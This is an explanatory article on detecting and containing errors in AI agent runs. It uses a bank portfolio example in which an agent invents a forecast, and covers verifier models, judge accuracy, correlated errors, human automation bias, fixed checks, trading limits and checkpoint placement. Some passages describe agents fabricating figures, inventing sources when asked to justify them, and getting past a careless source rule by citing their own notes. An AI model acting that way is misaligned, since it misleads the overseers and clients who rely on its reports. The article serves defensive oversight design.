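Judging whether a run failed is easier than finding its first mistake. There are only two possible answers to whether it failed, but the first mistake in a 30-step run could be at any of the 30 steps. Evidence of failure can also come from anywhere in the run, such as an error message near the end. To find the first mistake, a judge has to work out what the agent knew at each step, then distinguish the original error from later errors it caused.

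Even so, the judges weren't good at the easier question. Rahman and colleagues scored them with F1, which combines the share of failures that a judge flags with the share of its flags that are correct. The best scores were 69.9% on software and 88.2% on terminal tasks. However, 541 of the 721 terminal runs had failed, so a judge that flagged every run without reading it would score 86%. On software it would score 68%, better than five of the six judges.

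GPT-5.5 wrongly reported a mistake in more than half of the correct software runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 reported none in about two thirds of the failed ones. This partly explains why Opus found so few first mistakes, since it couldn't name the right step in a run where it reported no mistake. All six models are older than the best ones available in December 2026, which may do better.

### Scout, a small verifier trained on labelled runs

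Rahman and colleagues also trained a verifier, Scout, specifically for this job. It has 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), about a hundredth as many as Qwen 3.5-397B. They started with the open model Qwen3-4B-Thinking and trained it on 1,904 software and terminal runs in which every step was labelled correct or wrong.

The labels came without explanations, so the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash write one for each. Scout first learned to reproduce these explanations and verdicts. It then wrote four analyses of each run, and reinforcement learning favoured the ones whose verdicts best matched the labels.

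The reward had to discourage Scout from simply approving everything, because most steps are correct even in a failed run. Let $R_c$ be the share of correct steps that it approves and $R_i$ the share of wrong steps that it catches. If the reward were the average of the two, a verifier that approved every step would still earn 0.5. The researchers multiplied them instead, so the reward for a failed run is

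$$r = 0.7\,R_c R_i + 0.3\,v$$

where $v$ is 1 if Scout correctly concludes that the run contains a mistake and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a failed run has 27 correct steps and 3 wrong ones. If Scout approves 24 of the correct steps and catches 2 of the wrong ones, it earns $0.7 \times 24/27 \times 2/3 + 0.3$, or about 0.71. If it approves every step, it earns nothing.

Scout located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger judges. The researchers then had it choose among several finished attempts at each task by picking the one it rated most likely to be correct. They compared its choices with those of two Gemini models and with single attempts by Claude Opus 4.6:

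| Test | Single attempt | Chosen by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Chosen by Gemini 3 Flash | Chosen by Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 81.8% | 84.3% | 80.9% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 75.6% | 75.8% | 77.4% | 78.0% |

The gain on Terminal-Bench is large, but the test has only 89 tasks, so 8.4 points is about seven or eight tasks. On software tasks, Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 76.8% in single attempts, and Scout's choices raised that by only 1.2 points. In biological data analysis, which it was not trained on, Scout raised the success rate from 50.1% to 53.2%.

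### Why interrupting a run is riskier than choosing a finished one

Rahman and colleagues suggest that a verifier could also stop an agent as soon as it makes a mistake. This is riskier than choosing among finished runs, because an interruption changes what the agent does next and can spoil a run that would have succeeded.

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured this risk by training a small critic to predict, during a run, whether it would fail. Given a failing run and a successful one, the critic rated the failing run as riskier about 94% of the time. If it predicted failure with enough confidence, the harness either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On questions that require several facts, these interruptions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to between 35% and 39%, while GLM-4.7's fell by at most 4 percentage points.

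Whether interruptions help depends on three rates. Let $p$ be the share of tasks that the agent fails without them, $r$ the share of those failures that they rescue, and $d$ the share of successes that they spoil. The success rate then changes by

$$p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

In a pilot test on simulated household tasks, the agent failed 89% of the time without interruptions. Interruptions turned about 12% of the failures into successes and about 56% of the successes into failures, raising the overall success rate by roughly 4.5 percentage points. At the same rates, interruptions would lower the success rate of an agent that failed only 30% of the time by about 36 points. Even an accurate critic can therefore make an agent that usually succeeds perform much worse.

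Nearly all the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent was already about to succeed. MiniMax's success rate fell further, to 24.7%, when the general warning was replaced with a more specific explanation of the problem, written by the agent's own model. The critic was tiny and the interruptions were crude, so better designs may do less harm.

Vasudev and colleagues also calculated the maximum gain from each approach on the same questions. Interrupting only the runs that would otherwise fail would add 4.0 to 7.7 points, depending on the model. Always choosing the better of two finished runs would add 6.7 to 11.0 points. Choosing between finished runs can still return the worse one, as Gemini 3 Flash's results on Terminal-Bench suggest, but it can't make a good run fail.

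The bank could let its agent prepare five plans and choose one before sending any orders, but it couldn't place five sets of orders and keep the best. Choosing also works only if at least one plan is sound, and none would be if the agent invented a forecast for fund A every time.

### When the reviewer has the same blind spot

A second model is much less useful if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If each model accepts a share $p$ of false claims, both accept the same one with probability

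$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the additional overlap from errors they share. Suppose $p$ is 20%. Independent models would both accept 4% of false claims, but with a correlation of 0.36 they would both accept 9.8%.

A common remedy is to choose a second model from another company or family. In the example, lowering the correlation to 0.26 would cut the overlap only to 8.2%, but halving each model's error rate would cut it to 4.2%, even if the correlation stayed the same.

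Gorbett and colleagues found a similarly small effect when they tested 15 open-weight models with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. These tests used fixed true-or-false claims, and the researchers note that errors may be even more closely related when one model judges text another has written.

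*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer as each other. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although they had no publicly known connection.

Two reviewers can also share an error because they read the same material. A model from another company would still find 8% on the bank's assumption sheet and have no reason to reject it. If both models read a summary that left out the failed search, neither could discover that the figure had no source. A second copy of the agent's own model that could open the original files would be more likely to catch the error than a different model that saw only the memo, because the copy could check where the number came from.

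### Voting and debate

Voting among several models helps when their mistakes differ. But in Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families carried little more information than two independent ones. Their task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\phi$, the number of independent votes they are worth is

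$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.18 independent judges. On the first set of questions, the panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. On a second set, the panel scored 77.7% and its best member 84.2%.

A test of legal knowledge had a similar result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) explains that no method of choosing among the models' answers can succeed on questions they all get wrong. The share of such questions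 was close to zero on multiple-choice tests but higher in open-ended mathematics and code, which are more like the bank's task.

Debate adds discussion to voting, but it did worse than voting alone in 2023 tests by Huang and colleagues. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds, producing nine responses in total, solved 83.0% of school mathematics problems. A majority vote among nine separate answers solved 88.2%, compared with 76.7% for a single answer. Voting helped because the model made different mistakes in different attempts.

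Disagreement between runs could be more useful to the bank than the winning answer. If nine separate runs forecast anywhere from 5% to 9% for fund A, the spread would suggest that the figure had no fixed source. A vote would hide the spread by returning a single number. However, all nine runs might give 8% even without a source, because it's an ordinary figure for a share fund.

### What human reviewers need to see

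Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it properly. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found it in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. They also found that people monitor an automated system less carefully when they also have other tasks to attend to.

Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. A bank's investment committee does a different job, but it also sees an AI's answer before reaching its own.

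In *Another potential AI problem*, Crosman (2026) reported concern among bank leaders about "glazed-eyed workers" who miss mistakes because the AI is usually right. A more accurate agent could make this worse. If one memo in 100 has a serious error, someone who reads five a week will see one about every 20 weeks, and the careful checks in between will seem unnecessary.

To have a fair chance of catching the 8%, the committee would need more than a polished memo. It would need to see what lies behind the numbers:

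| Figure in the plan | What the reviewer should see beside it |
|---|---|
| Expected return of 6.0% above cash | The forecasts it depends on, 8% for fund A and 6% for fund B |
| Forecast of 6% for fund B | The research file that contains it |
| Forecast of 8% for fund A | The record of a search that found no entry |

The search record should come directly from the harness's log, because an agent asked to justify a figure may invent a source. The puzzle-solving models that Ding and colleagues studied often defended their mistakes with details that weren't there.

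Reviewers could also write down their own estimates before they see the agent's. That would reduce the agent's influence on them, but it probably wouldn't expose a figure as plausible as 8%. The missing source is much stronger evidence of a mistake. Since no one can open every file behind a long memo, reviewers should first check the figures that have no source, and the bank's plan has only one.

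## Which fixed checks and limits could stop a bad plan?

A fixed check could have stopped the bank's plan at step 2. In a fixed check, ordinary code compares the agent's work with a set condition and either passes or rejects it, so the result is the same every time, however persuasive the memo is. If the program that stores the assumption sheet had accepted a forecast only with a reference to the research file behind it, the agent could not have saved its 8% forecast for fund A. But each fixed check covers only one kind of mistake, and several checks a bank would normally run would pass the invented 8%.

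### A source for every number

A source rule requires every stored number to come with the name of a file, a place in that file and a date. When the agent submits a row for the assumption sheet, the program opens the file and checks that its figure matches the one in the row. Fund B's 6% matches, but Fund A's row has no file to open, so the program rejects it before the optimiser can use it. The same rule would have stopped the drug-trial figures that GPT-5.4 entered in a client's table after its search returned no results.

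An agent could satisfy a careless version of this rule without a source. It could save a note containing the 8% and cite the note, so only files the agent can't write to should count. It could also cite a genuine file that gives 8% as the forecast for another fund, so the program has to match the fund and the quantity as well as the number.

A calculated figure such as the 114% weight needs different treatment, because no research file contains it. Its source is the optimiser's calculation and the inputs to it, so the program can mark a result as unsupported whenever one of its inputs is unsupported. The mark would then pass from the forecast to the weight and on to the memo's expected return of 6.0%. Gurram's monitor had no such step and would have accepted the optimiser's output as a tool result. The program should keep these marks in its own records, because a model that summarises the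 work may drop them.

A number can have a source and still be wrong. In October 2011 the US brokerage Knight Capital used test data in a weekend exercise, and on Monday morning one of its trading desks was still using that data to generate price quotes. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which also reports that the firm had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data. A source rule that also required a recent date and a "live" or "test" label would probably have caught the mistake.

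### Comparison with a second source

A second-source check compares a stored number with another record of the same quantity and rejects the stored number if the two differ too much. The check works well for facts with one right value. *TradeTrap* showed its trading agent a false price of $100 for Apple, when a second price feed would have given a figure about two and a half times as high.

Forecasts are harder to check this way because honest forecasters disagree. Suppose an outside research firm forecasts 6% for fund A. A tolerance of 1 percentage point would reject the agent's 8%, but it would also reject many honest forecasts. In Ang and colleagues' system, the highest and lowest forecasts for large US companies were 8.5 points apart, and a tolerance wide enough to allow for that would accept the 8%.

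The second source also has to be independent of the first. Two news services that carry the same false press release will agree perfectly.

### Range and unit tests

A range test rejects any value outside set bounds. If the bounds for a share fund's excess return were 0% and 12%, the test would reject a forecast of 80% and pass one of 8%. Lowering the upper bound to 7% would catch the agent's 8%, but it would also block many sound forecasts.

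A unit test checks that a number measures the right thing on the right scale. Some programs store 8% as 0.08 and others as 8, and confusing them makes a forecast a hundred times too large or too small. A range test would also catch the forecast that is too large, but it can miss a confusion between total return and excess return, which is the return above cash. Suppose cash earns 3.7% and fund A should earn 6% above that, so a research file gives its total return as 9.7%. If the agent entered 9.7% as the excess return, the figure would have a genuine source and lie within the range. The optimiser would then put 189% in fund A and minus 120% in fund B, and the plan's true risk-adjusted return would be about minus 1.4%, worse than leaving all the money in cash.

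That honest mix-up would do more harm than the invented 8%. The bank could catch it by labelling every return "yearly, above cash" or "yearly, total" and having the optimiser reject any return with the wrong label. This check works only if the label is right, and it can't detect a false number that is correctly labelled.

### Recalculation by ordinary code

In a recalculation check, a program repeats the agent's arithmetic and compares the results. This catches copying mistakes, broken formulas and totals that don't match their parts. In *TradeTrap*, adding up the true trading record would have shown that the agent no longer owned the shares it kept selling.

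If the program starts from the assumption sheet, it will confirm everything in the bank's plan, because the weights of 114%, minus 53% and 39% add up to 100% and the orders match the weights. The check might even mislead a committee, which could read "independently recalculated" as support for the forecasts.

If the program started from the research files instead, it would look up fund A's forecast, find no entry and stop with an error. Both versions use the same arithmetic, but this one doesn't assume the agent's inputs are correct.

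### A task statement fixed at the start

Because an agent can lose or change its instructions during a long task, the bank can write the task in a file that the agent can read but not edit, and have a program compare later results with it. For the portfolio, the file might contain these lines:

- The only permitted assets are cash, fund A and fund B.
- Return forecasts must come from the bank's research files.
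- If a forecast is missing, stop and report it.
- Risk aversion is 3.
- No weight may be below 0% or above 40%, except for cash.

This check would catch an agent that added a third fund, forgot the cap, or lowered the risk aversion to 2, which would make every unconstrained position in the funds 50% larger. It would miss anything the statement leaves out. If the bank had written only the first line, both the invented forecast and the 114% weight would have passed. It would also miss a mistake in the statement itself, and a program can't check a plan against an instruction as vague as investing "prudently".

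The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, included a similar idea in a framework on AI it issued in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework suggests that a bank may document what an agent is and isn't designed to do, which data and systems it may access, what actions it could take, and when a person should review or suspend it. Such a document covers everything an agent does, so a statement for a single task can be much more specific.

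### Testing how much depends on one forecast

A sensitivity test reruns the optimiser with a slightly different forecast, and for the two funds the formula for the weights gives the result directly. If the forecast for fund A rises by $\Delta\mu_A$, its weight rises by

$$\Delta w_A = \frac{\Delta\mu_A}{\lambda\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)} = \frac{0.01}{0.0228} \approx 0.44$$

for each percentage point. One extra point of forecast return therefore adds 44 points to fund A's weight. It also takes 39 points from fund B, whose forecast hasn't changed.

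| Forecast for fund A | Weight in A | Weight in B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −18% | 66% |
| 6% | 26% | 26% |
| 7% | 70% | −13% |
| 8% | 114% | −53% |
| 9% | 158% | −92% |

A committee that saw this table would know that the plan depends on a figure no one can estimate to within a point. The test can also show how wrong the forecast would have to be to change the decision. With the agent's risk estimates and 6% for fund B, the agent's plan beats an even split of 26% in each fund only if fund A's expected excess return is above 7%, so the plan loses its advantage if the forecast is 1 point too high.

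But the sensitivity test doesn't show that the 8% is false. Fund B's weight is just as sensitive to fund B's forecast, which came from the bank's researchers. The test identifies the numbers that matter most, and the source rule identifies which of them have no support. Here, that is only fund A's forecast.

### Why a scenario test can be circular

Suppose the agent tests its plan by simulating 10,000 possible years of returns from a normal distribution, using its own forecasts of 8% and 6% and its own risk estimates. The plan's average return across these years will be very close to 5.96% above cash, with a standard error of 0.14 percentage points. The agent could then report in its memo that 10,000 scenarios support the expected return.

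Running more simulations doesn't expose the error, because the simulation draws returns from the agent's own forecasts. The plan's true expected return is 3.68%. A million draws would make the average more precise, but the returns would still come from the wrong distribution. The simulation would also put the chance of doing worse than cash in a given year at 34%, when it is about 40%.

Step 5 of the illustration avoids this circularity because the bank chooses the market falls without using the forecasts, but those falls are not evidence that fund A will earn 8%.

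### Limits that contain the damage

A limit restricts what the agent may do, whatever its reasons. The table shows the plan that the optimiser would choose from the false forecast under different limits:

| Limits | Weights in A and B | Claimed risk-adjusted return | True risk-adjusted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 114% and −53% | 2.98% | 0.70% |
| No short positions or borrowing | 67% and 0% | 2.67% | 1.33% |
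| The same, with a 40% cap on each fund | 40% and 14% | 2.36% | 1.56% |

The optimiser wants more than 40% in fund A, so it stops at the cap. Given that holding, the best weight for fund B is

$$w_B = \frac{\mu_B}{\lambda\sigma^2} - \rho\,w_A = \frac{0.06}{0.12} - 0.9 \times 0.40 = 0.14$$

The remaining 46% stays in cash. With the true forecast of 6% for both funds, the plan has an expected excess return of 3.24%. Subtracting a risk charge of 1.68% leaves 1.56%, compared with 1.58% for the best possible plan. On €100 million, the invented forecast costs the equivalent of about €20,000 a year with the limits, compared with about €880,000 without them.

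The limits achieve this without detecting the error. The 8% forecast stays on the assumption sheet, where it can carry over into the next plan, and the memo's claims are still overstated. Any forecast for fund A above about 6.3%, even 80%, would produce the same 40% and 14% weights. For the same reason, the limits can hide the problem from a sensitivity test, since raising the forecast from 8% to 9% changes neither weight while the cap is in place. A bank that uses both should run the sensitivity test with the limits switched off.

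Limits also reduce gains when the forecast is right. If fund A were going to earn 8% above cash, the plan without limits would be worth 2.98% and the capped plan 2.36%. In this example, the limits save 0.86 points when the forecast is false and lose 0.62 points when it is true. An agent whose forecasts are usually good could lose more from tight limits than it gains.

A separate cap on each fund doesn't limit the total enough, either. If the agent had invented 12% for both funds, it would have put 40% of the money in each, leaving 80% in two funds that nearly always move together. The true value would have been 1.15%. A joint cap on similar funds would work better.

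### Why even a wrong limit can help

Banning short positions often improves portfolios built from imperfect estimates, even when the ideal portfolio would include some, although in theory a limit cannot improve an optimal portfolio. Jagannathan and Ma (2003) explained why in *Risk Reduction in Large Portfolios*. They also found that, with the ban in place, a covariance matrix calculated directly from past returns performed as well as more elaborate estimates.

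Their explanation concerns the minimum-variance portfolio, which ignores return forecasts. *A Note on "Risk reduction in large portfolios"*, by Jagannathan, Ma and Zhang, restates the main result that a portfolio with limits is identical to one without limits built from an adjusted covariance matrix. Banning short positions is equivalent to lowering some of the estimated covariances. An optimiser tends to short assets that seem to move closely with the others. Unusually high covariance estimates are often partly due to chance, so the ban tends to lower the estimates that most need correcting.

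The same algebra works for return forecasts. When a cap binds, the conditions for the best portfolio become

$$w = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\Sigma^{-1}(\mu - \delta)$$

where $\delta$ is zero for any fund below its cap, and for a fund at its cap it measures how much the score would rise if the cap were slightly looser. For fund A, it is

$$\delta_A = \mu_A - \lambda\sigma^2(w_A + \rho\,w_B) = 0.08 - 0.12 \times (0.40 + 0.9 \times 0.14) \approx 0.017$$

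The cap therefore has the same effect as cutting the forecast from 8% to 6.3%. That is very close to the true 6%, but only because 40% happens to be a good cap. A cap of 60% would put 60% in fund A and nothing in fund B, with a true value of 1.44%.

### Limits must sit outside the model

A program can keep every portfolio weight below 40% by refusing orders that would break the limit, whereas an agent may forget or misread the same limit if it is only written in the prompt. None of the seven trading agents whose released code Wang and Saxena examined enforced a position limit or a stop-loss (a rule that closes a position once it has lost a set amount) outside the language model. None of the 15 papers described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model to respond.

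In one simulated market, either hard loss limits outside the model or an automatic freeze on orders prevented the crashes that fake headlines had caused. Either measure also stopped agents that sold into a falling market from making the fall worse. The trading pause that US exchanges use for individual shares did not start in any of 300 runs with a fake headline, so a bank would be taking a risk if it relied on the exchange's protections instead of its own. However, the simulation concerned crashes caused by many agents, not a bad plan from one.

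### The US market access rule and Knight Capital

US brokers that trade directly on an exchange must have automatic limits. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in 2010. It requires controls that are reasonably designed to block certain orders before they reach the market:

- orders that would exceed a preset limit on credit or capital, added up across each customer and across the firm
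- orders whose price or size is outside appropriate bounds, either singly or over a short period
- orders that appear to be duplicates

The broker must also review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

Knight Capital showed what can happen without fixed checks and limits. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. In July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. The new code reused an on-off setting that had once started Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

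On 1 August, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. The old function was supposed to stop once it had filled a parent order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted filled shares and hadn't retested the function, so the server kept sending child orders. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were full, but that information never reached the router.

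The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks within 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed about $3.15 billion of others it had sold short. It lost more than $460 million. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the agency's first enforcement action under the rule.

The Knight case involved no language model, but the firm had fixed checks, and the SEC explains why each one failed. One check required an order's price to be within 9.5% of the best price in the market. Most erroneous trades could pass it because the problem was the number of orders, not their prices. The check also didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened for use in the opening auction, which included all 212 orders.

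Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unexplained trades, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop an order. The screen staff used to monitor positions didn't display the limits or raise automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these as alerts and no one acted on them.

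Knight could have caught the fault with a much simpler check, comparing the orders leaving its router with those that entered it. The SEC notes that Knight had no such control. A program that counted the shares in each parent order and blocked any trades beyond that number would have stopped the cascade at the first surplus trade, and it would not have needed any information about Power Peg. Knight could have looked for such gaps after an earlier loss in 2011, but it only fixed the system involved and added an item to a checklist.

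For the bank's plan, limits of this kind would at most catch bad orders, not the error that led to them. A capital limit of €100 million would block the order for €114 million of fund A. But if the agent had a ban on short positions and no cap, it would send a single order for €67 million at the market price, which is within the capital limit and not a duplicate. US rules also require a broker to have reasonable grounds to believe it can borrow a share before selling it short. That check might have stopped some of Knight's sales, but it doesn't test whether a short position is a good idea.

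Trading desks also commonly have a "kill switch" procedure for halting automated trading when it becomes erratic. In *GenAI on Wall Street*, Shen (2025) calls it the most critical control in modern automated trading. But it depends on a visible symptom, and the bank's agent would show none because it would trade exactly as planned.

### What bank supervisors ask for

Bank supervisors have long worried about bad assumptions in financial models. A "model" here is a quantitative method such as a credit score or a portfolio optimiser, not a language model. From 2011, the main US guidance was SR 11-7, a letter in which the Federal Reserve told banks to manage the risk of basing decisions on incorrect or misused models. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

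The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes several practices relevant to invented inputs. It says banks should document and assess a model's main assumptions, the judgments behind it and the choice of data. They should generally validate the model before first using it, then keep monitoring whether it performs as expected. Reviewers need expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough influence to get changes made. The guidance also warns that several models can go wrong together if they rely on the same assumption. The bank's assumption sheet creates the same risk because every later step depends on it.

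These practices would not reliably catch the 8%. A validator who tested the optimiser before its first use would find that it solves the problem correctly, but the agent could still invent a forecast in a run months later. Comparing a model's output with what actually happens is also recommended, but for fund A's forecast that could take centuries. Validation of the optimiser therefore has to be combined with a check on the inputs to each run, and a source rule is the easiest way to check them.

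The Federal Reserve expects SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Its definition of a model also leaves out simple arithmetic and rule-based software. If the bank in the illustration were American, the guidance would probably cover the optimiser, but neither the agent that invented the forecast nor the fixed checks that could have caught it. The guidance leaves banks to choose controls for excluded tools under their own risk management. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks'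 use of AI, including agents. The request was still at the planning stage in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

The OCC's November framework partly fills this gap. It covers generative AI and agents, which it calls "super intelligence", following an executive order. The OCC (2026) suggests that controls could be stricter where a failure would have worse consequences, however advanced the technology is. By this standard, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The bank's agent would therefore need stronger controls for preparing orders than for writing memos. Morrison Foerster lists reversibility and provenance among the factors a bank could consider when it classifies a use of AI, but also notes that the framework, a guide for examiners, creates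 no enforceable requirements for banks.

Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), has taken a broader approach. The AI risk management guidelines it issued on 7 October 2026 apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The parts on oversight and risk management systems take effect in October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle follow a year later. Fintech News Singapore's *Proposed Rules Show MAS Is Ready to End Unchecked AI Growth* reports that, in its November 2025 draft, MAS expected institutions to detect drift and unusual behaviour, be able to switch a system off, and validate it again after a significant change.

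## Where should checkpoints go, and what should happen when one finds an error?

The most useful checkpoints come right after a claim enters the work and right before an irreversible action. When a checkpoint finds an error, the agent has to remove the false claim and everything derived from it, and returning to an earlier saved state often won't do that. How many more checkpoints to add depends on how many errors they catch, how often they reject good work and what resources they use.

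### A hundred steps, checked every ten

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds at a 100-step task 37% of the time without checks or recovery. We can divide the task into ten blocks of ten steps and add a check after each block. Each block is free of mistakes with probability $g = 0.99^{10}$, or about 90.4%. If the check rejects a block, the agent redoes it until it passes.

Let $c$ be the share of bad blocks that the check catches. A version passes if it is good, or if it is bad and the check misses it, so the chance that an accepted block is good is

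$$\frac{g}{g+(1-g)(1-c)}$$

All ten accepted blocks must be good, so the chance of success is this number to the tenth power.

| Share of bad blocks caught | Chance that an accepted block is good | Chance of success | Average steps run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 37% | 100 |
| A third | 93.4% | 51% | 103 |
| Four fifths | 97.9% | 81% | 108 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 111 |

Redoing bad blocks adds little work here. A check that catches four out of five bad blocks provides most of the benefit of catching them all, but almost a fifth of the tasks still fail.

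The calculation assumes that the check never rejects a good block, that redoing a block does no harm, and that every retry has the same 90.4% chance of success as the first attempt. The last assumption is the weakest, because an agent that invented a forecast once may well invent it again. If half of the bad blocks had a cause that persisted through every retry, the agent would finish only 61% of its tasks, even with a perfect check. It would get stuck on the rest, which is still better than delivering a wrong result.

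False alarms waste work and let more errors through, because when the agent discards a good block, it may replace it with a bad one that passes. If a check catches 80% of bad blocks but also rejects 20% of good ones, success falls from 81% to 77% and the agent runs 135 steps. As a judge of software runs, GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of bad work but also 55% of good work. At those rates, success would rise only to 66%, and the agent would run 236 steps.

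*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives a general version of this formula. A check reduces the share of accepted errors only if it passes good work more often than bad work. Two checks that each catch four fifths of bad blocks would raise success to 96% if they missed errors independently, but two models that read the same summary probably won't.

### What each check costs

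Checking more often means less work to redo after an error, but more checks to pay for. Zhao and colleagues give the expected cost of $n$ steps with a perfect check after every $k$ steps as

$$T(k) = \frac{n}{k}\,(k+v)\,(1-e)^{-k}$$

where $e$ is the error rate per step and $v$ is the price of a check, measured in steps. The first factor is the number of blocks, the second is the cost of one attempt at a block, and the third is the average number of attempts. For 100 steps with a 1% error rate, the costs are as follows.

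| Steps between checks | Check costs 1 step | Check costs 4 steps | Check costs 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 202 | 505 | 1,717 |
| 10 | 122 | 155 | 287 |
| 20 | 128 | 147 | 220 |
| 25 | 134 | 149 | 211 |
| 50 | 169 | 179 | 218 |
| 100 | 276 | 284 | 317 |

The best spacing is

$$k^* = \tfrac12\left(\sqrt{v^2+\frac{4v}{\beta}}-v\right), \qquad \beta = -\ln(1-e)$$

This gives a best spacing of about 9.5, 18 and 33 steps for the three values of $v$. When errors are rare and checks take little work, the best spacing is close to $\sqrt{v/e}$, so a check that takes four times as much work should come about half as often. The total work changes little near the best spacing, so a rough estimate of $v$ is good enough.

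False alarms can push the best spacing either way:

- If the check rejects a fixed share of good blocks whatever their length, every spacing becomes more expensive by the same proportion and the best one stays the same.
- If longer blocks give the check more to object to, the best spacing shrinks. With a 1% chance of a false alarm per step and a check that costs one step, it falls from 9.5 steps to 6.6.
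- If a person clears the false alarms, each one adds to the price of checking. Suppose a fifth of good blocks raise an alarm and clearing one takes as long as 15 steps. The best spacing then rises to about 18 steps.

Zhao and colleagues tested the formula with GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 arithmetic steps, with an error rate of 4.9% per step. When each check took 1, 4 or 16 model calls, the spacings that used the fewest model calls in total, among those they tried, were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as they had predicted. With a check every four steps, 1 of 100 chains failed, compared with 49 of 100 in a separate set without checks. But the checker was a program that recognised every error. The error rate also varied sharply between points in a chain, so a retry at a hard point was less likely to work than the formula assumes.

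The same trade-off appears in robots. *Agentic Robot* (2025) compared checks every 10, 20 and 50 steps. On long tasks, success fell from 61.8% to 55.8% when checks were 50 steps apart, while checks every 10 steps mainly added time. Spacing made little difference on short tasks.

Human checks usually take the most time. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model for placing them, based on the accuracy of each step and the time a person spends confirming the work, finding an error and waiting for the agent to redo it. In a test with simulated agents, 48 people finished tasks 13.54% faster with these checks than with a single check at the end, and 39 preferred the extra checks. The model assumes that people recognise every error, but participants in an earlier eight-person trial failed to identify the error in 5 of 40 tasks.

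### Where a check does the most good

Spacing checkpoints evenly makes sense only if all steps are alike, and the bank's seven steps are not. The forecasts enter at step 1, nearly everything afterwards depends on them, and only step 7 leads to trades. Checking every second step would miss the assumption sheet if the checks started at step 1, and the orders if they started at step 2.

A claim is easier to check when it enters the plan, because the evidence is still at hand. At step 2, a program only has to find which file contains the 8%. By step 6, a reviewer has to trace a 6.0% expected return back through the weights to the forecast.

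An early check also leaves less work to discard. An agent that catches the error at step 2 has to discard one row of a sheet, but if it has already written the memo, it also has to discard the weights, the scenario results and the memo. Xie and colleagues measured this in a team of agents by planting an error and correcting it at different times. On average, the team produced 1.0 rounds of contaminated work before a correction at round 2, 2.9 before one at round 4, and 3.9 before one at round 6. The measure counts wrong material produced before the correction, so it was almost certain to increase with later corrections, but that is also the material someone has to clean up.

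The formula undervalues the last check before an irreversible action because it assumes that the agent can redo any block. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) argues for a strict check at this point because an agent can recover from a wrong refusal by trying again, but may never find out about damage that raised no error. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that a system can check a whole plan in advance only if the plan is complete. Otherwise it has to check each action as the agent proposes it, and a review after the run can't prevent harm. The bank can check its whole plan in advance, since the plan is complete before the first order goes out.

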